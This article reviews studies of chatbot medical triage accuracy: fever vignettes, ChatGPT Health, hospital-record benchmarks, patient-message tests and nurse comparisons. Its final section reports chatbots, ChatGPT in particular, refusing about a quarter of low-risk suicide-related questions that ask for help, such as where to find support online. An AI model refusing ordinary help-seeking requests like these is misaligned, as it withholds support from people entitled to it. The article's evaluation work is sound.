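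The two versions also describe the test itself differently, giving different dates for the patient visits, different reasons for the mix of cases and different meanings for "refer today". The last difference matters most because a model can separate "today" from "now" only if the instructions make clear what each involves. The first version's table of diseases also differs from the 40, 60 and 100 split by seven cases.

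### Would the results carry over to a clinic?

Of the test's 200 patients, 160 need a referral and 100 need it immediately. These proportions are far lower in real clinics. *Child acute illness presentation and referrals at primary health clinics in Malawi* (Iroh Tam, Twabi and colleagues, 2024) examined records of 155,931 children at eight health centres. Clinicians rated 186 of them (0.1%) as emergencies and 33,633 (21.6%) as "priority", and the centres referred 3,004 (1.9%) to hospital.

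The children were in Malawi rather than Nigeria, and many had complaints other than fever. The referral rate is also an imperfect measure of need, since 372 children whom the health centres had sent home later went to the hospital. Even so, the gap between 1.9% and 80% is too large for these limitations to explain.

How common each level is does not affect level recall, as long as the cases within a level are similar, but it does change the practical effect of an error. If a model wrongly refers one in ten of the patients whom the clinic could treat, it adds 4 unnecessary referrals to 160 necessary ones in the test. Among 1,000 patients of whom 19 need a hospital, the same error rate adds 98 unnecessary referrals, about five for every patient who should go.

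A referral also doesn't guarantee hospital care. Iroh Tam and colleagues found that only 55% of the referred children reached the hospital. Families may have to pay for transport and travel a long way, so unnecessary referrals use up money and effort that they may need for a real emergency.

The 40 "treat here" vignettes are therefore a small sample of what would be the largest group in a clinic. Gabriel and Olawuyi consider different settings by changing the penalty for each kind of error, and a different approach does best in each of their three scenarios, but they describe the penalties as illustrative.

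### How far three models can take the argument

Meta released both Llama models in 2024, so only Claude Sonnet 4.6 is recent. Gabriel and Olawuyi also tried Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, but left them out because the connections to the companies' servers were unstable. Three models, each with a different pattern, are too few to support the paper's conclusion that failure modes do not depend on a model's size or developer, particularly as the smallest behaved very differently from the other two.

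In the first version, Gabriel used a single prompt and acknowledges that different wording might change the results considerably. Gabriel also claims there that clinically engineered systems with built-in WHO guidelines beat general-purpose models by up to 28.5 percentage points. But that is the accuracy gap between two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, so it is not evidence that the clinical engineering helped.

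Gabriel is the founder and sole developer of Iyawo Clinical Decision Support, a product that runs on Claude Sonnet. The company, Iyawo Health, paid for the second version from its own research budget. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the 28.5-point claim, which favours the product's approach, but is less of a concern for the middle-level results, where Claude does badly.

Gabriel and Olawuyi suggest that a clinic could use a model like Llama 3.1 8B safely if a physician reviewed every "refer today" answer for a patient who seemed severely ill. But someone would first have to identify those patients, and the model had missed 77 of the 100.

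## Why did ChatGPT Health do best in the middle?

In the Nigerian test, Claude and the larger Llama model almost never chose the middle level correctly. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a widely reported study, found the opposite pattern in OpenAI's consumer health tool. The tool was usually right about patients who needed a doctor within days or weeks, but often wrong about emergencies and about people who could stay at home.

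OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only the symptoms and medical history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether a problem such as lack of transport made it hard to get care. This produced 960 answers, each from a new chat.

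Half of the vignettes have a single correct level. The table shows the 480 answers to those.

| Gold label | Answers | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 128 | – | 45 (35%) | 83 (65%) |
| B (weeks) | 128 | 8 (6%) | 119 (93%) | 1 (1%) |
| C (24–48 hours) | 160 | 2 (1%) | 123 (77%) | 35 (22%) |
| D (emergency) | 64 | 33 (52%) | 31 (48%) | – |

Some journalists misread the 35% and 48% as error rates. These figures are the shares of cases that the tool got right, so it was wrong about 65% of the non-urgent cases and 52% of the emergencies.

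### Does a default at "24–48 hours" explain the shape?

If the tool defaulted to C when a case was unclear, it could produce an inverted U in accuracy, because it would get unclear C cases right and move unclear emergencies down. The emergencies fit this account, since all 33 that the tool missed went to C, according to the study's peer review file.

The results at the other levels fit a default at C poorly. A model with that default should also move unclear B cases up to C, but ChatGPT Health overrated only one of 128 B cases. It should rarely move C cases up to D, but ChatGPT Health did so 35 times. Compression towards the centre of the scale doesn't explain the results either, because it would push C cases down to B rather than up to D.

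Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this pattern to "central tendency bias", a pull towards the middle levels, and suggest that the training data may contain too few cases at the extremes. The tool did avoid the bottom level: it chose A at most 55 times, although A was correct 128 times. But it chose D at least 66 times, slightly more than the 64 times D was correct, so it was not generally reluctant to send people to an emergency department. It had trouble identifying which people to send, and its answers separated the D cases from the C cases with an AUROC of only 0.64.

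The two ends therefore need separate explanations. At the non-urgent end, accuracy depended mostly on whether the vignette included test results. The tool got 66% of the A cases right with results, but only 3 of 64 when it had just symptoms and history. It recommended a doctor for the rest. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the tool sent none of the non-urgent patients to an emergency room. An appointment is a fairly sensible suggestion for someone with palpitations whom nobody has examined, but the gold label is A in both versions, so the test counts it as an error.

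At the top, the tool's explanations often mention the danger and then discount it because the patient is not yet in obvious distress. One asthma patient had low blood oxygen and had already used an inhaler four times. The tool noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and chose C. Another patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The tool recognised "early or mild" ketoacidosis in some of its answers and still chose C, although even a mild case is an emergency. (A model's stated explanation may not be the real cause of its answer.)

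### How much depends on one asthma patient?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also break down the errors by area of medicine. Nearly every area has only one scenario with a single correct level, so these figures show how the tool did on individual patients. The tool answered each scenario 32 times, in two versions under 16 conditions each.

| Gold label | Scenario | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sore throat with mild fever | 19 |
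| A | Blood in the urine after exercise | 13 |
| A | Harmless palpitations | 12 |
| A | Rectal bleeding in a young adult | 1 |
| B | Mildly underactive thyroid | 32 |
| B | Growing mole | 31 |
| B | Raised liver enzymes | 31 |
| B | Low platelet count | 25 |
| C | Back pain, possibly from infection or cancer | 31 |
| C | Chest pain on exertion | 30 |
| C | Passive suicidal thoughts; first psychosis (average of the two) | 26 |
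| C | Bell's palsy | 10 |
| D | Diabetic ketoacidosis | 27 |
| D | Asthma attack | 4 |

The 64 emergency answers come from two patients, presented in four vignettes. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. Recall was 12% for that patient and 84% for the other, which is higher than recall at C. The 16 conditions hardly changed the answers, so the margin of error on the overall 48% is wider than the roughly 12 points either way that 64 independent answers would give. With only two patients and such different results, we can learn very little about emergencies in general from the average.

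Bell's palsy has a similar effect one level down, at C. The tool sent this patient to an emergency department in 22 of 32 answers, and those 22 make up most of the over-triage at that level. It was too cautious about facial weakness and not cautious enough about asthma. No single cut-off on a severity scale would correct both errors, because the tool treated the less urgent patient as the more urgent one.

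After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health answered D all 128 times. Including these answers raises recall at D to 83%, compared with 35% at A, 93% at B and 77% at C, so recall no longer drops at the top of the scale. However, the team collected the extra answers on 27 January, by which time OpenAI might have changed the system, and textbook cases are easy by design. Neither set of emergencies is a fair sample, so the test can't show how often the tool misses emergencies overall.

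The low recall at the bottom is better supported. All four A patients had results below 60%, and no single patient is responsible.

### The cases with two accepted answers

The other 30 vignettes accept either of two neighbouring levels, which makes them easier to get right. They do not inflate the results in the middle, because Ramaswamy and colleagues scored them separately and none of them are in the tables above.

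Of these 30 vignettes, 24 accept either C or D, and they describe 12 patients with conditions such as appendicitis, a blood clot in the leg or bleeding from the stomach. If the physicians had put some of these patients firmly at D, the emergency figure would have depended on more than two patients. ChatGPT Health gave an accepted answer 99.5% of the time in these cases, but two of the four letters counted as correct in each one.

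They also make overall accuracy a poor measure of performance. A program that always answered C would give an accepted answer for 38 of the 60 vignettes, or 63%. ChatGPT Health's accuracy was about 81%.

The study's best-known result about bias comes entirely from these cases. In half of the conditions, the patient mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. This remark is an "anchor", meaning information that may pull a judgement towards it. The tool's answer differed from its usual one in 3.3% of cases without the remark and 13.3% with it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The reported odds ratio is 11.7, while the raw percentages give only about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same scenario, and it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

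epocrates, a clinical reference service, summarised this as a marked shift towards less urgent care. In fact the odds ratio counts shifts in both directions, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In the cases with a single correct level, the remark had no detectable effect on under-triage. The team also found no detectable effect of race, gender or barriers to care, but the test was too small to rule out an important difference in how the tool treated Black patients.

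### Objections from the reviewers and OpenAI

Nature Medicine published the reports of its three anonymous reviewers. One argued that people with a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot, and that vignettes written by clinicians don't resemble what patients type. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the tool is available at any hour and that OpenAI's own health benchmark includes emergency referrals. They also began describing the study as a stress test and changed its title to name the product instead of referring to consumer AI in general.

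They also argued that if the tool missed half the emergencies when the information was clear and complete, it was unlikely to do better with messier messages. This is plausible but untested. A real patient might leave out the blood oxygen level, but might also give it if asked.

Another reviewer suggested letting the tool reply in its own words. The team still required it to answer with a letter, because that makes scoring reproducible, but listed this as a limitation. The team agreed with the same reviewer that 960 answers are not 960 separate tests if the 16 conditions barely affect the result.

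This reviewer also checked whether the tool's required confidence scores were useful. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Within a single vignette, higher confidence did not predict a correct answer, so a user could not have used the score to spot the dangerous advice.

ChatGPT Health's suicide helpline banner, which is separate from the triage letter, did not follow the severity of the risk either. In a closer analysis requested by the reviewer, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had thought of a method, but in 23 of 32 answers to one patient who had not.

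OpenAI objected mainly to the test's format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, the company said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. The objection describes the test fairly, but it does not show that a conversation would have led the asthma patient to an emergency department.

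### Do letters give worse results than free text?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose models to examine the effect of the format, because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. Their first experiment used 17 new scenarios and five models. The models were right 63.6% of the time with the original study's answer format, including the compulsory letter, and 70.1% of the time when they received ordinary patient messages and could reply freely.

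The difference was much larger for one asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs. Two Claude models did so every time in both formats. The clinical content was the same throughout, so for three of the five models the letter requirement alone turned nearly every correct recommendation into an under-triage. (Whether such a model loses track of the urgency or only fails to report it is a question about its internal workings.)

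An earlier version of the paper concluded from this experiment that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The current version withdraws that general claim and adds a second experiment, in which the researchers gave six models the original 60 vignettes without the remarks about family or barriers to care. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping all the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

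| Wording | Form of answer | Accepted answers | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format with letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now scored lowest. With the original wording, removing the compulsory letter and the other format instructions made little difference (80.6% against 81.4% on the same cases). The score for emergencies was 50%, but every one of those answers told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so the two language models that converted the replies to letters had to choose between "24–48 hours" (C) and "now", and they chose C. Many of the replies also depended on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading.

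The two experiments show that the format can change a result in either direction, depending on the model and the case. They do not show how much of the change came from the advice and how much from the scoring, because each format produced a new answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies.

The second experiment also provides a fairer comparison for the headline figure. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic form. The six models' 17% should therefore be compared with 25%, not with the 52% that covers all 16 conditions. In the original format, the six models made eight errors, all on the symptoms-only version of the asthma patient, which again suggests that this case is unusually hard.

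An anchor can change the answer even in a clear emergency, at least for some models, which qualifies the original finding about anchoring. In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended an emergency department for the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis in all eight conditions without the reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight with it.

### Newer models and other tests

Nobody can repeat the original test exactly. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, report that the public can no longer use the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, and that OpenAI has not disclosed that version's instructions or safeguards. Mount Sinai's press release for the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), said the team planned to test updated versions. No such test seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

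Newer general-purpose models do much better on the same emergencies. Yamin and colleagues gave the vignettes to GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which caught 94–100% of the emergencies. But these models also raised more false alarms, sending 12–28% of the other patients to an emergency department, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health. Yamin and colleagues argue that much of the original under-triage reflects how the tool balanced missed emergencies against false alarms. They scored only whether a model recommended emergency care, so their results do not show whether the newer models still overrate the A cases.

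OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical sources, also missed fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same vignettes and found that it rated 12.5% of the emergencies too low. It missed 25% when it had only the symptoms and none when it also had test results. ChatGPT Health missed slightly more with test results (56%) than without them (47%), although with two patients this difference could easily be chance.

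Accuracy can also be U-shaped on a nearly identical scale. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 at each level. The chatbots correctly classified 46% of the vignettes at level A, 20% at B, 52% at C and 94% at D, so they did worst at the level where ChatGPT Health did best. In 97% of their errors, they rated the urgency too high.

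Requiring the model to answer with a letter does not explain the contrast. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the list of levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, recall was still lowest at B (30%) and highest at D (96%). The definition of B may explain part of the contrast. Their B meant an assessment within a week, while ChatGPT Health's B allowed a few weeks. A narrower level is easier to miss, and theirs is also closer to C.

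The psychiatric subject matter is another possible reason, but the little evidence from ChatGPT Health does not support it. The tool answered correctly 81% of the time for its two psychiatric patients at C, compared with 52% for the 15 chatbots at that level. However, the cases were different, and the chatbots ran without the instructions and safeguards that a company adds to a consumer product. Either difference could explain the gap.

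## What do hospital records and larger tests show, and how do nurses compare?

The fever test and the ChatGPT Health study used vignettes that researchers wrote. Larger tests use hospital records and real patient questions, so the cases are messier. In these tests, some models do worst with mild cases, some overuse a middle level, and on hospital records models tend to miss the most urgent patients. The gold labels also vary more in quality, because many of them are the level that a single nurse or doctor chose.

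### Hospital records

The largest study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models saw each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and chose a level of the Emergency Severity Index. The gold label was the level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned when the patient arrived.

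DeepSeek v3.1 matched the physician in 59% of cases and Gemini 2.5 did so in 44%, yet their quadratic weighted kappas were almost identical (0.467 and 0.465). On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by 0.15 to 0.74 levels. GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode had the smallest average difference but the lowest kappa, 0.18. It disagreed with the physicians in 60% of cases, so its errors must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out.

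(The abstract credits both DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4 with a kappa of about 0.467 and an accuracy of 61.7%. The results table gives Claude a kappa of 0.402 and an accuracy of 48%, and DeepSeek an accuracy of 59.4%.)

Nedos and colleagues do not break these results down by level or say how many patients were at each one. We therefore cannot tell from their study, the largest, whether accuracy was U-shaped, or even whether 59% is better than answering "level 3" every time.

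In another part of the study, the models had to send each patient to one of 15 destinations. Most were specialties such as cardiology, but two were based on severity, with a shock room for the sickest patients and a fast track for minor problems. Claude Sonnet 4 did well with eye patients but very badly with patients who belonged in the shock room or fast track, many of whom it sent to internal medicine. This looks like weakness at both ends of the severity scale, but the model may simply have preferred specialties to severity categories when it had to choose between them.

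Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used the same index for 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The study has no patients in common with the Greek one, whose records begin in June 2024. Its gold labels came from specialist nurses rather than physicians.

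Weighted kappa in the German study ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The highest value came from a prompt that took the model through the triage decision step by step, the only approach to reach what the researchers count as substantial agreement. When the researchers repeated the test, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases.

Benning and colleagues also asked which patients needed the emergency department and which could go to an urgent care practice. This decision needs only one cut-off, but kappa was 0.30 or lower for every model. A model can therefore agree well with nurses across five levels and still be poor at choosing between the emergency department and urgent care.

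Two other studies used MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston, so they are not fully independent. Gaber and colleagues tested three Claude models from 2024 on 2,000 MIMIC cases, and tested one of them again with a search tool for medical abstracts. The best version matched the recorded level in 66% of cases. All four versions had trouble recognising the most urgent patients, although none confused the most critical cases with the least serious ones. The sample had few patients at level 4 and none at level 5, so the study barely tested the models on mild cases.

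Gaber and colleagues also report a more lenient score, which accepts most answers that are one level too urgent. With vital signs included, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 64% to 82%. So 18% of its answers were one level too urgent, and the other 18% were not urgent enough or much too urgent.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern at the top of the scale, with GPT-4o assigning level 1 to patients in MIMIC records less often than the nurses had. One possible reason is that level 1 is for patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention. A nurse can see that someone is struggling to breathe, but the model has only a short description and a few measurements. Claude did the opposite in the Nigerian fever test, where it sent most of the middle cases to hospital immediately.

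The French study seems at first to support a weakness in the middle. Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, trained three systems on 657 patients in Lille, using recorded conversations with the triage nurse as well as vital signs. The most successful system combined a French language model with a conventional classifier. On the six-level French scale, its AUROC was above 0.85 at levels 2, 4 and 5 but only 0.75 at level 3. (It was perfect at level 1, which had just four patients.)

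These figures probably do not describe how the system would handle new patients. Its reported accuracy was 90%, but the learning curves show 100% accuracy on the 526 training patients and about 50% on the 131 validation patients. Combining the two groups gives almost exactly 90%, so the reported figure seems to include patients whose correct levels the system had already learned. Answering "level 3" for everyone would have been right for 54% of the patients, slightly better than the system did on the validation patients. The results for each level seem to have the same problem, so they are weak evidence about how well the system judges the middle levels.

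### Questions from patients

AcuityBench is a collection of 914 cases with urgency levels from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now). It draws on health conversations, Reddit posts, portal messages and vignettes, including 78 from the ChatGPT Health study. Linzmayer and colleagues tested 12 models on the 527 cases with a single clear label. Accuracy ranged from 53% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85% for Claude Opus 4.7. Half of these cases are emergencies, so a program that always answered D would score 50%.

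The models generally did better with urgent cases than with mild ones. They often rated A and B cases too high, made fewer errors at C, and did best at D, so their accuracy did not follow a U or an inverted U. The pattern resembles the over-triage that Weilnhammer and colleagues found in psychiatric cases. Individual models differed a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 260 of the 262 emergencies but overrated many milder cases. GPT-5-mini got 87% of the A cases right and had the lowest over-triage rate, but it rated 16% of all cases too low.

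Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, defaulted to C so often that they made almost no errors at that level. Llama's recall was 16% at A, and its overall error rates imply that it was at most about 10% at B, close to 100% at C and roughly 70% at D. Its high recall at C therefore doesn't show that it judged that level well.

The same Llama model avoided the middle level in the Nigerian test, where it got only 5 of 60 middle cases right. So a default level depends on the scale, the cases and the instructions as well as the model. The Nigerian test asked what a health worker should do with a feverish patient, while AcuityBench asked what advice to give a stranger and used a scale with one more level.

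The answer format also affects the ratings. Linzmayer and colleagues also let the models reply freely and had GPT-4.1 convert each reply to a letter. When Llama had to choose a letter, it rated 31% of cases too high and 15% too low. In free text, it rated 2.5% too high and 36% too low, and it almost stopped moving mild cases up to C.

All 12 models changed in the same direction. On average, free text improved accuracy at A and B but reduced it at C and D. In emergencies, replies often began by suggesting a call to the doctor and mentioned the emergency department only later. Converting the replies to letters introduces error, since GPT-4.1 agreed with two human readers on 75% and 84% of them. But the two readers agreed with each other on only 73%, and GPT-4.1 did not consistently choose lower levels than they did.

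### A middle level that models use too often

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested how well six mostly small models sorted 300 messages from a medical advice website into four levels: self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24–48 hours, and emergency care. The leading models did worst at the third level, where none had an F1 score above 0.341.

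F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a model's answers at a level that are correct, and is low if either is low. Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.341 was low mainly because of poor precision. The published figures imply that it correctly identified between 57% and 78% of the 37 messages that belonged at the "24–48 hours" level. But it also assigned at least 65 other messages to that level, so fewer than one in four of its "24–48 hours" answers were correct.

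The prompt probably contributed to this. It instructed the models to choose the higher level when unsure between two neighbouring ones, and not to use self-care for active or persistent symptoms. A model that follows these rules will move many mild cases up to a middle level.

When two models both chose review within 24–48 hours, they were right only 24–27% of the time, compared with 91–98% when both chose self-care. The models all tended to overuse the 24–48 hour level, so agreement from a second model added little.

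The gold labels are uncertain as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed labels for the 300 messages, and two researchers then changed 114 of them. No clinician settled the final labels. Zhou and Li report that the people writing the labelling rules also struggled with the borders around the middle levels, often because a message left out how severe the symptoms were or whether they were getting worse.

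### When the right answer is a question

A doctor who receives a vague message can ask for details before choosing a level, but most triage tests do not allow this. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) allows four actions: asking for details, or choosing from a three-level scale of self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. Each case reveals information in up to three rounds, and the right action can change between rounds. For example, "I feel dizzy" calls for a question, but dizziness with weakness on one side of the body calls for emergency care.

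Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 rounds, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. The table shows the average recall.

| Correct action | Patient's words only | With short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19% | 34% |
| Self-care | 55% | 45% |
| Non-urgent care | 48% | 73% |
| Urgent care | 73% | 76% |

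Without the instruction, recall on the three-level scale was lowest in the middle, but this does not suggest a special weakness there. With random error alone, the share of middle cases missed would about equal the sum of the shares missed at the two ends. That sum is 72%, but the models missed only 52% of the middle cases. Their most common mistake on these cases was to ask another question, which is less serious than choosing the wrong level.

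With the instruction, recall in the middle rose by 26 percentage points and nearly matched recall for urgent care. But precision hardly changed. Only 54% of the models' recommendations for non-urgent care were correct, compared with 52% before. When the right action was to ask a question, the models recommended a non-urgent appointment 42% of the time. Much of the gain in recall therefore came from telling more people to see a doctor.

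With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 5 of 51 urgent rounds, down from 8 without it and the fewest of any model. But it recommended professional care in 70 of the 123 rounds where the patient needed only self-care or a question, up from 53. Some of the extra referrals were premature rather than wrong, since the patient might have needed a doctor once the details were clear.

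Missing information accounts for some of the errors. On the public half of the test, models given the instruction averaged 58% accuracy over all rounds but 74% in the final round of each case, when they had all the facts. The final rounds also contained a different mix of actions, so the additional facts may not explain the whole difference.

GPT-5.5 also drafted the cases and converted every model's reply into one of the four actions. A public health doctoral student checked the cases flagged in review, and a medical trainee reviewed those that required clinical judgement. Two reviewers examined 120 of the converted replies; one agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% of them and the other on 85%. These checks support the broad pattern, but not small differences between models.

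The table below lists the studies whose results say something about individual levels.

| Study | Sample | Scale | Source of gold labels | Weakest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaber and colleagues | 2,000 hospital records | Five levels, but none at level 5 | Staff at triage | Most urgent |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,000 hospital records | Five levels | Nurses at triage | Most urgent (underused) |
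| Lansiaux | 657 hospital patients | Six levels | Three senior physicians | Level 3, but probably includes training data |
| Linzmayer and colleagues | 527 clear cases | Four levels | Physicians or earlier studies | The two mildest for most models |
| Zhou and Li | 300 patient messages | Four levels | AI draft, revised by two researchers | Review within 24–48 hours |
| Hua and colleagues | 269 rounds of patient messages | Three levels, plus asking a question | AI draft with human checks | Non-urgent care without the instruction, self-care with it |

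### How accurate are nurses?

Nurses also make many triage errors. Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million US emergency visits and estimated that nurses had chosen the wrong level in 32% of them, too urgent in 29% and not urgent enough in 3%. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to only 66% of the patients who went on to need a life-stabilising intervention.

These figures make the nurses look somewhat worse than they were. Sax and colleagues judged each decision by the care the patient later received, which a nurse cannot know in advance. Chest pain that turns out to be harmless may still justify an urgent level on arrival.

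Nurses' error rate limits what a comparison with their labels can show. If nurses are wrong in 32% of cases, a model that always chose the correct level would match them only 68% of the time. In the MIMIC studies, general-purpose models that had seen no example cases matched the recorded level in about 49–66% of cases. The error rate comes from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough, but a score of 66% on such records could come from a good model or from one that makes the same mistakes as the nurses.

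Lee and colleagues found that asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 79% to 81% on the handbook's teaching cases but lowered it from 57% to 51% on MIMIC. They suggest that errors in the nurses' labels may be partly responsible for the drop. The MIMIC records also contain less information than the teaching cases, so the model's reasoning may have been worse.

Earlier studies mentioned by Sax and colleagues suggest that nurses use level 3 too freely. If so, some patients labelled as level 3 belong at level 2 or 4, which would distort results for the middle level in particular. A model that gave these patients the right level would lose recall at level 3 and appear to scatter middle cases.

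But this kind of correction can't explain all of the models' over-triage. According to Sax and colleagues, nurses tend to rate patients as more urgent than they are. If the Greek physicians did the same, models that chose even more urgent levels than the physicians were even further from the right answer.

Lansiaux compared nurses and AI systems with the same expert labels and reported that the nurses were right only 30% of the time. This figure is not credible, so the paper offers no sound evidence that the AI systems outperformed the nurses. The nurses and experts reportedly assigned the same number of patients to each level. With those numbers, even randomly shuffling the nurses' levels among the patients would produce 36% agreement. The results table also implies that about 330 nurse ratings were more than one level away from the expert label, but the paper elsewhere gives the number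 as 47.

### How far do experts agree on middle cases?

Senior doctors agree more often when they have time and the same information. Three emergency physicians independently rated every patient from the conversation and vital signs before the French systems made their predictions, and they were unanimous in 76% of cases. If all the other cases were two-to-one splits, each physician would match the majority about 92% of the time on average. Disagreement among the physicians would then explain an error rate of about 8%, although this average does not show which levels they disagreed on most.

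AcuityBench gives a breakdown by level for the 667 cases that five physicians each rated. Each case's label is the middle of the five ratings, and a case is ambiguous if the ratings were too far apart. The counts below come from the published totals and leave out boundary labels such as C|D.

| Label | Cases rated by physicians | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 85 | 31 (36%) |
| B (weeks) | 132 | 30 (23%) |
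| C (24–48 hours) | 119 | 57 (48%) |
| D (emergency) | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Nearly half of the cases at C were ambiguous, more than twice the share at D. This is partly due to the method, because when the five ratings are spread across the whole scale, the middle rating is likely to be B or C. The method cannot fully explain the result, since B is also a middle level and had a smaller share of ambiguous cases than A. The choice between C and D also depends on what a clinic can do and what requires a hospital, which a short message may not reveal.

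In the most ambiguous cases, it makes little sense to call one answer correct. Another physician reviewed 20 of them and agreed with the panel's label in 6 and with GPT-5.4's in 10.

Physicians can disagree even on the clear cases. If three choose C and two choose D, the ratings are close enough for the case to count as a clear C. A model that answers D is marked wrong, even though two of the five physicians gave the same answer. But if four physicians give the same rating and the fifth gives one two levels away, the case counts as ambiguous.

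Suppose a model gets 90% of the clear cases right at every level, but only 50% of the ambiguous ones, on which experts disagree. With the numbers in the table, its recall would be 75% at A, 81% at B, 71% at C and 82% at D. Expert disagreement alone would make recall at C about ten percentage points lower than at B or D.

Labels from a single nurse or doctor can have a larger effect. In the noisy-judge model, random errors in both the labels and the answers lower recall in the middle to about 52%, so a recall of around 50% on hospital records does not prove a special weakness at the middle levels. Disagreement over labels cannot plausibly explain Llama's recall of 10% or less at B, because those cases had clear labels and Llama chose C so often that it got nearly all the C cases right.

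## Can chatbots tell middle levels of suicide risk apart?

One prominent claim that chatbots fail at middle levels of suicide risk comes from a study in which the researchers never asked a chatbot to rate anything. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published it in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, some asking for statistics, some for support, and some for information that could help a person harm themselves. Thirteen clinicians scored each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use a direct answer for self-harm. The average score put the question at one of five levels, from very low to very high.

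404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that a research team tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024. The team asked each model every question 100 times, collecting 9,000 responses in total. Two researchers then recorded whether each response was direct, giving specific information on the question, or whether the model refused, changed the subject or stayed general.

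ChatGPT and Claude directly answered every very-low-risk question, and no model directly answered a very-high-risk one. Between these extremes, the rate of direct answers did not follow the risk levels clinicians had assigned. ChatGPT answered directly 73% of the time at the low level and 78% at the high level, while Claude did so 69% of the time at the high level. According to HealthDay (2025), the odds of a direct answer at the low, medium and high levels did not differ significantly from those at the very low level. McBain and colleagues concluded that the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the intermediate levels.

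### Answering a question is not rating it

The study cannot show whether the models distinguished low from high risk, because a yes-or-no decision about answering can mark only one border on a five-level scale. A chatbot that ranked all 30 questions exactly as the clinicians did, but refused only the "very high" ones, would behave the same way as a chatbot that could recognise only the most dangerous questions. Asking the models to place the questions on the clinicians' scale would have shown whether they could tell these levels apart.

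The middle levels also have no agreed standard for when a chatbot should answer, because the clinicians judged how risky a direct answer would be but did not say how often a chatbot should answer a medium-risk question. They also rated questions rather than the people asking them, who might be researchers asking a high-risk question or people in danger asking a harmless one.

A single refusal boundary near the top of the risk scale describes ChatGPT and Claude fairly well, but not completely. ChatGPT declined to answer low-risk questions about a quarter of the time, often when they asked for help, such as where to find support online. Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, reports that the researchers cautioned that a chatbot might be reacting to particular words. Some refusals therefore probably depended on the topic or wording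 rather than the level of risk.

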